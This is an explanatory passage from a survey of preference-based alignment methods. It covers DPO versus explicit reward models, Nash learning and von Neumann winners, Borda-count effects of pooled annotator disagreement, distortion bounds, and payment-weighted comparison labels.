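If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, and an online round then improved the win rate by at most about one point. They also replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap score ROUGE, and an online round brought no improvement. Checking is no easier than writing in that second test, because computing ROUGE-L requires the reference summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it.

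The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward model that had failed to learn the metric would also bring no improvement, whatever the reason for the usual gap. The experiment with two-word summaries is more informative, but it also used labels from GPT-4o instead of humans. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. This is better evidence, since we would expect it if checking summaries is simple.

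### Learning words instead of meanings

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) question part of this explanation. They ask why a policy trained with DPO judges answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model built from the same network and data. If the policy judges less accurately because it must also learn to write good answers, it should judge badly when writing is hard.

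They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward model picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model. However, the implicit reward model never produced a correct route when asked to generate one.

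A policy can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them, because its implicit reward measures change relative to the reference policy. It can score correct answers higher than incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$ without raising the correct answers' total probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta=1$, the probability of a correct answer might rise from one in a billion to only 2.7 in a billion, so the policy would still almost never produce it.

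Razin and colleagues trace the difference in accuracy to how each model computes its score. An ordinary reward model turns the whole answer into a list of numbers $h$, its hidden representation, and takes a weighted sum. If training changes only the weights, one comparison changes the score of a new answer $y$ in proportion to

$$h(y)\cdot\big(h(y^+)-h(y^-)\big).$$

The score rises if the new answer resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one. The representations used to compare answers largely reflect meaning, so an answer can score higher even if it shares no words with the preferred one.

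An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens, and raising one token's probability leaves less for the others. If people prefer "Yes, I agree" to "No, I disagree", training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word. This can make "Absolutely" less likely, even though it could begin an equally good answer. Razin and colleagues prove that, when answers are one token long and the representations are held fixed, an implicit reward model does no better than chance on tokens that did not appear in training.

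They also trained both kinds of model to prefer four sentences that express agreement to four that express disagreement. Both models ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was still right every time, but the implicit one was right only 2% of the time because training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

The effect was smaller but still clear on realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

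| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

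The third row shows the opposite result. Razin and colleagues' theory explains why implicit reward models fail when the wording changes, but they leave open why these models sometimes do better on a new subject.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may affect the quality of a trained policy's answers, and reject it only as the reason for poor judgement. But Swamy and colleagues used the reward model's higher accuracy as evidence for their view, and sensitivity to wording could also explain that accuracy. The experiment with two-word summaries is harder to explain by wording alone, since the theorem predicts failure even for one-token answers, though very short summaries may share more words with the training data.

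### Repeating the process, or borrowing its labels

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared one round of offline DPO with iterated DPO. They labelled a public dialogue dataset with a reward model, which they treated as the true reward and also used to evaluate the results. For iterated DPO, they fitted a second reward model to these labels and used it to rank new answers in each of three rounds. The policies were versions of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters.

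Iterative training did not beat offline DPO until the third round. Its average win rate was 41.2% after the first round, 61.8% after the second and 72.7% after the third, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's preferred answers.

Zhang and colleagues also attribute much of the gap to the reward model, but emphasise its simpler structure. On top of the shared network, an ordinary reward model has one weight for each hidden feature, while an implicit one has a weight for each pair of feature and vocabulary token. With 2,000 features and 50,000 tokens, that is 2,000 weights against 100 million. When they flipped labels at random, only the implicit model could memorise them. So even two models built on the same network may not be able to express the same reward functions in practice, although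 the equivalence theorem requires that they can.

Their method, DP3O, keeps the reward model but doesn't generate new answers. It fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the policy to match a weighted average of the human label and the reward model's predicted probability. The label counts as 100%, so if the reward model predicts 70% for the answer the human preferred and the two have equal weight, the target is 85%. With a target below 100%, training no longer pushes the difference in reward between the two answers towards infinity. The next table shows average win rates with the original labels and with some of them flipped.

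| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.9 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterated DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's results as comparable to iterated DPO's, but with unflipped labels DP3O closed only half the gap. Still, the improvement shows that a reward model can help even when the policy never trains on its own answers. The results were worse when the predicted probabilities came from an implicit reward model instead of an ordinary one.

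With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward model was barely better than guessing. Iterated DPO treated the reward model's rankings as certain, and its win rate fell with each round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%. The flipped labels also hurt offline DPO, but it used them only once.

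## What happens when no single reward function fits the choices?

RLHF and DPO both assume that a single reward function explains the comparisons. The assumption fails if no reward function can express a person's goal, or if the labels come from people who want different things. Training still produces scores in such cases, but they may not measure what the developer thinks they do.

### Which preferences can a reward express?

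In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the average of some number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from their four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
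- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If and only if all four conditions hold, we can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The preferences determine these numbers except for an added constant and a positive scale factor.

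Some reasonable goals break the conditions. Suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping its average accident risk at or below 1%. A fast route with a 2% risk breaks the limit, so a slow route with no risk is better. But choosing between the two routes by coin flip gives an average risk of 1% and is faster on average than always taking the slow route, so it is better still. This violates independence, because mixing each route equally with the slow one reverses the preference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward rules out goals that people can't compare or trade off.

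The four conditions give a number to each whole trajectory, but reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each step that depends only on what just happened. Bowling and colleagues show that this takes one more condition. Adding the same step $t$ to the front of any two trajectories must multiply the difference in their values by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The value $u$ of a trajectory that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

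$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Together, the five conditions are provably necessary and sufficient. If $\gamma$ is always 1, rewards simply add up, and the fifth condition is equivalent to an additivity axiom from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022).

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give examples of tasks that no reward given step by step can express. One task amounts to having a robot visit two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and press a different colour in each. The two good runs are red then blue and blue then red. Together they contain the same steps as the two bad runs, red twice and blue twice. If rewards add up, the two pairs of runs have the same total, so the good runs can't both be better than the bad ones. "Always move in the same direction, whichever it is" fails for a similar reason.

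Adding the first button the robot pressed to its state solves the problem. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that takes a full description of the environment and task, and either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

### A group whose preferences form a cycle

A group can break transitivity even if each of its members is perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three answers:

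| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts that people choose each answer in a pair half the time, when the true rates are 67% and 33%. More labels would not reduce this error.

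If all the scores are equal, the policy gains nothing by moving away from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time, the trained policy will too, although two in three annotators prefer C to A. But if the mix of annotators changes slightly, to 34% of the first type and 33% of each other type, A gets the highest score, and a policy that simply maximises the score always gives A.

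### The von Neumann winner

Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The von Neumann winner is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Even when no single reward function fits the choices, there is always a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy, though it may have to choose its answers at random.

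Suppose a policy gives the three answers with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Against an opponent that always gives A, it wins two thirds of the time with C, one third with B and half with A, so its win rate is $\tfrac12+(p_C-p_B)/6$. Against B the win rate is $\tfrac12+(p_A-p_C)/6$, and against C it is $\tfrac12+(p_B-p_A)/6$. All three win rates are at least one half only if the three probabilities are equal, so the von Neumann winner gives each answer one third of the time.

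No reward function makes this policy the only optimal one. If the three rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, and if they differ, an optimal policy never gives the answer with the lowest reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) makes the same point about playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

With the 34%, 33% and 33% split, the von Neumann winner chooses A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use a similar example to argue that this solution changes smoothly with the population and better reflects its diversity. The mixture is fairer, but it isn't necessarily better on average. Always choosing A gives one annotator their best answer, one their middle answer and one their worst, while the mixture gives every annotator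 their best, middle and worst answers about a third of the time each.

#### Finding it without a reward function

Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a game between two players, each acting in a separate copy of the environment. A person compares the two trajectories, and the player whose trajectory is preferred gets 1 while the other gets 0. At equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

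If people's choices depend only on how the trajectories end, each player can use an existing algorithm for tasks whose rewards change between episodes. The rewards change here because the value of an ending depends on what the opponent does. For choices that depend on whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt a more complex algorithm. Both methods need people to compare new trajectories during training.

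If a single reward function does explain the choices and actions have predictable results, the von Neumann winner is the best policy. If outcomes are random, it may not be, because an action can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, as with Yu's method.

Munos and colleagues developed a version for language models that can use existing comparisons. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions also don't depend on which pairs people compared, unlike the scores of a misspecified Bradley–Terry fit.

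Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current policy $\pi_t$ with the reference policy to get an opponent $\tilde\pi_t$.
2. Use the preference model to estimate how often each answer beats the opponent's answers.
3. Start from the opponent's probabilities and increase those of the answers that win most often:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big),$$

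where $\eta$ sets the step size. If the opponent gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the win rates are 50% for A, 38% for B and 62% for C. With $\eta=1$, C's probability rises from 10% to about 11%. Once C becomes common, B starts to win more often, and then A, so a policy that only played against itself could go round in circles. Blending in the reference policy prevents this. Munos and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The last policy is the one that converges, so developers don't have to store earlier ones.

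This proof treats the preference model as known. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), later work by Ye and colleagues also covers learning the preference model from a fixed dataset.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF policy 60% of the time. A version that played only against itself won 49% of the time, and one that played only against the starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues warn against concluding that their method is better, because the quality of the preference and reward models also affects the results, and they did not tune the settings carefully.

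### What do pooled comparisons measure?

Disagreement can mislead a reward model even when the majorities form no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator is. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. For $m$ possible answers,

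$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac1m\sum_b P(a\succ b),$$

where an answer counts as beating itself half the time. The Borda count is therefore an answer's average win rate against all the answers. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. It holds because the fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate match its observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

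The next table follows an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, with invented descriptions of the answers. Each user always picks the answer that is worth more to them.

| | Technical answer | Plain answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to 60% of users | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to 30% of users | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to 10% of users | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
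| Bradley–Terry score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

The technical answer has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of users prefer it to either alternative. But the plain answer beats the short one 90% of the time, which gives it the highest Borda count and the highest score.

Numerical ratings would avoid this mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to users' utilities by least squares learns the average utility of each answer. Rewards have this advantage over preferences only if a 10 from one user means the same as a 10 from another.

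Comparisons cannot always show which answer is better on average, however they are analysed. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. If answer B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half, B is better on average, but if it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, B is worse on average. Half the users choose B in both cases, so the comparisons are identical.

Borda count gives little weight to strong preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the information is worth −1 to 80% of students and 10 to the other 20%, its average value is 1.2, but the reward model learns to score answers higher when they omit it. But Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also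 gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

#### Detecting the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has an average $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the loss when people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\Big),$$

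where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version learns a probability for each of several possible scores.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward models chose between safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The last column shows how often the models picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

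| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its learned range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by the other. Learning a range didn't help by itself. The experiment tested the reward models but did not train a policy on them.

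The prompt and answer also explained less of the variation in the scores when the labels were pooled. In the version with averages and spreads, they explained 89% for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but 53% for both together. Developers can therefore look for signs of hidden disagreement without knowing who gave each label or why.

### How much can the average user lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage that disagreement can do. In their model, every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(b\,(u(x)-u(y)))$. The number $b$ measures how consistently users choose. If a user picks the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, $b$ is about 4.6. A method's distortion is the largest possible value, over all populations, of

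$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the method's policy}}.$$

A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the best possible average.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $b=4.6$, and answer A is worth 1 to 18.7% of users and nothing to the rest. All other answers are worth nothing to this minority and 0.1 to everyone else. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority only slightly prefers the others, so every pair of answers splits the population evenly. The labels give no clue which answer is A, yet its average utility is 0.187 and that of each other answer is 0.081, a ratio of 2.3. In general, if each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

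$$D=\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is 2.34 for $b=4.6$.

| Method | No limit on divergence from the reference policy | With a limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D$, the lowest possible | $D$ |
| RLHF and DPO | More than $D$, at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $b$ |

For $b=4.6$, $D^2$ is about 5.5. The figures assume unlimited data and come from analyzing one prompt at a time. In this setting, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy.

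The Nash guarantee has a short proof. Let $U(\pi)$ be a policy's average utility, and let $s=(\sigma(b)-\tfrac12)/b$ be the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and $b$. Because the curve is never steeper than 1/4, any two policies satisfy

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;b\Big(\tfrac14U(\pi)-s\,U(\pi')\Big).$$

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left side can't be negative. The highest average utility is therefore at most $D = 1/(4s)$ times that of the Nash policy.

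RLHF has no such protection when the comparisons mostly involve answers that the policy can give only rarely. The next example adapts one from Gölz and colleagues to $b=4.6$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Worth to 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Win rate against C | 4.6% | 4.9% | |

Users prefer answer A to answer B about 70% of the time. But if 99.9% of the comparisons are with a third answer, C, B gets a higher score than A because users choose B over C slightly more often than they choose A over C. Suppose the reference policy splits its answers between A and B and almost never gives C, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy from giving C much more often. RLHF then moves towards B, which has about a fifth of A's average utility. Nash learning compares A and B directly and moves towards A.

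If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any $b$. The examples with high distortion depend on a large mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy, but developers often collect comparisons of answers from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case.

Collecting several labels from each user could reveal more, since one person's choices together may identify a minority. But the lower bound still applies to any method, including RLHF and Nash learning, that rarely gives an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote.

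A policy can also do well on average but poorly for particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the Nash guarantee covers the whole population but not groups within it. Training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ overlapping groups could require solving up to $2^K$ learning problems, each with only a fraction of the data.

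### The case for a single reward

A single reward function can still be the right goal when users disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which assumes that each user's preferences and society's satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that society treats all users alike, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever every user is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of users' utilities. This sum is a single reward function, although pooled comparisons may fail to recover it.

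Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by average utility if users' deviations from that average are independent across answers, follow the same distribution for every answer, and meet a mild condition that normal distributions satisfy. In the table of technical and plain answers, the reward model fails to recover this ranking because users' opinions of the technical answer vary much more than their opinions of the plain one.

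A single reward may also be close enough when it doesn't fit the choices exactly. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) studies a version of Nash learning in which the payoff is a pairwise utility. If this utility is exactly a difference between two scores, Nash learning and RLHF have the same solution. If it is only approximately such a difference, the solutions differ by an amount roughly proportional to the mismatch. A simulation with 20 possible answers agreed closely with this prediction.

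Scores are also simpler to learn and use than pairwise win rates. Twenty answers have 190 pairwise win rates but need only 20 scores, and a reward model can rank new answers without comparing every pair. If a developer's annotators mostly agree, these advantages may outweigh the loss from ignoring the remaining disagreement. However, Zhao and colleagues show that comparisons can lead to a poor policy even when they all come from a single consistent judge.

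## When must we know how much better an answer is?

If a model could give the best answer to every prompt, its developer would only need to know how the answers to each prompt rank. But a model uses the same weights for all prompts, and a KL penalty limits how far training can move it, so improving one answer may make another worse. The developer then has to know which change matters more. Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt don't show this, even if a single, perfectly consistent judge makes them all.

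### One judge and two models

Suppose a developer must choose between two models that differ on three prompts. The last column shows how much each difference matters to the developer.

| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Preferred | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a medicine | Safe dose | Dangerous dose | Model 1 | 100 |
| Cover letter | One spelling mistake | No mistakes | Model 2 | 0.2 |
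| Birthday message | Plain | Lively | Model 2 | 0.2 |

Model 2 wins two of the three comparisons, but Model 1 is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use a similar example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to introduce a theorem that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the best of the available models.

Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer on one prompt and Model 2 gives the better answer on another. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers Model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers Model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only these comparisons gives both developers the same model, and one of them gets the wrong one.

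The proof assumes that each label depends only on which answer is better, with no noise that could reveal the size of the difference. It also assumes that people compare answers to one prompt at a time. If the two developers compared whole models, they would give different labels, although each label would still record only "better" or "worse". The missing information is how to weigh one prompt against another, and some comparisons could supply it. Those comparisons would be hard to collect. Whitfill and Slocum note that a person may need weeks to decide which of two language models they prefer.

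To test whether training improves answers to some prompts at the expense of others, they tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those losses may have risen because of noisy labels or overfitting, so the figure doesn't measure how often such trade-offs are unavoidable.

### A strategy that never wins a prompt

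Zhao and colleagues study how much a developer can lose in this way. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, such as going straight to a result or stopping to check each step. In their model, later training adds no new strategies but teaches the pretrained model which one to use for which prompt. The pretrained model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to make the same choice for many of them.

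This is a simplification, and researchers still debate how far such training creates new abilities. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models already show reasoning behaviours and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. They also assume unlimited, error-free comparisons between any two strategies on any prompt.

The next table is a version of their example, in which the model must use one strategy for all three prompts. A strategy gets two Borda points for each prompt where it ranks first and one where it ranks second.

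| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Strategy C is the best overall, although it is not the best on any single prompt. RLHF would choose A, because a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks options by Borda count. A different algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because if C were worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the comparisons would be the same but A would be the best strategy.

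#### How large the loss can be

Like Gölz and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average value to the actual average value. They prove that for any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any method of learning from comparisons, some set of values makes the distortion at least of order $\sqrt m$. There is only one judge, so the distortion doesn't come from disagreement between users, and the prompts take the place of voters.

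The proof is easiest to follow for a model that has 100 strategies and can't tell any prompts apart:

1. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups. Let the judge rank strategy 1 first on the prompts in group 1, strategy 2 first in group 2, and so on, with the other strategies in a fixed order.
2. Run the training method on these comparisons. Its policy can't give more than 10% probability to all of the first ten strategies, so at least one of them, say strategy 7, gets 10% or less.
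3. Now choose the values. In group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. In the other groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the judge's rankings.

Always using strategy 7 would give an average value of $0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.01=0.109$. The trained policy gets at most about $0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 0.01=0.019$, roughly a sixth as much. To cover models that can tell some prompts apart, the proof assigns prompts to groups at random, so the groups look similar to the model however it learns to sort the prompts.

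*Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) reports that a randomized voting rule can keep distortion to order $\sqrt m$ in ordinary elections, so the lower bound there can't be raised above that order. But the proof of the lower bound uses values chosen to make a given policy perform as badly as possible. Comparisons can't rule out that loss, though a typical loss could be much smaller.

### Do comparisons discourage backtracking?

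Zhao and colleagues argue that some reasoning strategies resemble strategy C. Their main example is backtracking, where a model rechecks and revises its work. A model can't easily detect its own mistakes, so one that backtracks often will waste effort on many problems to avoid errors on a few. The researchers examined DeepSeek R1's answers to ten problems and found that most of its backtracking was unnecessary.

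They then tested whether an annotator would penalise this habit. They took 50 questions each from the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each question. For each question, they selected two correct answers where possible, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the annotator, following either instructions modelled on those of Ouyang and colleagues or a short request to pick the better answer. The table shows how often it chose the answer with backtracking.

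| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Detailed | 41% | 22% |
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Short | 30% | 6% |
| Shortest of each kind | Detailed | 44% | 28% |
| Shortest of each kind | Short | 30% | 22% |

The simulated annotator always preferred answers without backtracking, even when both answers were the shortest of their kind, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

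However, both answers in each pair were correct, so the test captured the drawback of backtracking but not its benefit. An ordinary dataset would also contain pairs in which only the answer with backtracking was right, and an annotator who could check the result would prefer that answer. Whether training discourages backtracking depends on how common such pairs are. The researchers also did not train a model on these choices or ask people to make them.

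### Can noise reveal which prompt matters more?

These negative results do not contradict the theorems of Wang and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues, in which comparisons are enough to find a good policy. Those theorems assume that people make mistakes in a known way, so that their error rates reveal the differences in reward, whereas the theorem of Whitfill and Slocum and the $\sqrt m$ bound assume that people make no mistakes.

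If the choices follow the logistic model with the same amount of noise on every prompt, they show how to weigh prompts against each other. They leave only the constant for each prompt undetermined, which is harmless because it adds the same amount to every policy's score. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all possible models in the same way if and only if

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0.$$

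The constant $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, but the scale $a$ must be the same for all of them.

Zhao and colleagues show that another plausible kind of noise leaves the scale unknown. Suppose the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to its value:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{u(x,y_1)}{u(x,y_1)+u(x,y_2)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $u$ in place of $e^r$. Multiplying the values of all answers to a prompt by 10 leaves every choice probability the same, so the comparisons can't show how much the prompt matters.

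For example, suppose a model must use the same strategy for two prompts. People prefer strategy A to strategy B 90% of the time on the first prompt, and B to A 75% of the time on the second.

| Assumption | Gain from A on prompt 1 | Gain from B on prompt 2 | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic choices | 2.20 | 1.10 | A |
| Proportional choices, with values of 0.9 and 0.1 on prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
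| Proportional choices, with values of 0.09 and 0.01 on prompt 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 | B |

All three rows predict the same percentages, so more comparisons of this kind couldn't show which row is right. Zhao and colleagues prove that with proportional choices the distortion can be of order $m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is worse than the $\sqrt m$ for error-free labels because that bound holds even when the values on each prompt add up to 1, whereas here some prompts can matter far more than others. The result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who require choice probabilities to depend on differences in reward, because here they depend on ratios.

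The logistic model has the same problem if some differences are harder to notice than others. Suppose people spot a spelling mistake 99% of the time but a dangerous medical error only 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the correct spelling an advantage of 4.6 and the safe medical advice an advantage of 0.85. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* argues that a weak preference may mean the difference was hard to judge rather than small. Whitfill and Slocum point out that even if people noticed both errors nearly every time, the fit would treat them as about equally important.

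Most datasets also include each pair only once, so whether we can infer the size of a difference from noise depends on how well the reward model identifies similar pairs.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

The most direct remedy is to ask people for the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum had annotators choose the better of two answers and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. If $w$ is the stated amount, the reward model minimises

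$$\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)-w\big)^2.$$

They also built a version of DPO that puts the policy's implicit rewards into this formula. Its loss resembles IPO's, except that the annotator sets the target gap for each pair, while IPO uses the same gap for every pair. They prove that, with enough data, a policy that maximises the learned reward is the best available model. For the proof, they assume that the payments are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same.

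Five annotators made more than 25,000 of these judgements on answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. One annotator was willing to pay 6.34 for a proper explanation of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message, but another pair of answers, about the phrase "nuclear family", differed by only 0.13. The annotators reported that naming an amount made each label take roughly 6–10% longer.

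These annotators said what they would pay but did not actually pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research that finds no major difference between stated and real payments, but it is hard to know what people would really pay for a better chatbot answer. Other annotators valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset includes both kinds of label. On a small set of shared examples, annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

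#### Testing the payments

In the first experiment, two hypothetical models differed in their answers to only three prompts. Annotators compared the answers, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the method that used payments favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method that used payments succeeded 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%.

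This is the most direct evidence that payments help with trade-offs, because it tests them against people's choices between whole models. Comparisons alone also usually led to the right model. However, annotators who have just put a price on each improvement may add up those prices when they choose a model, which would make the payments look more accurate than they are.

The second experiment used a reward model as the judge. DPO learned which answer scored higher, while the new method learned the exact difference in score and achieved a mean reward about 50% higher. But the comparisons contained no noise, so DPO could not infer the size of the differences from inconsistent choices.

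The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human labels. The first five rows of the table show how often each method favoured the answer people preferred.

| Measure | DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
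| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

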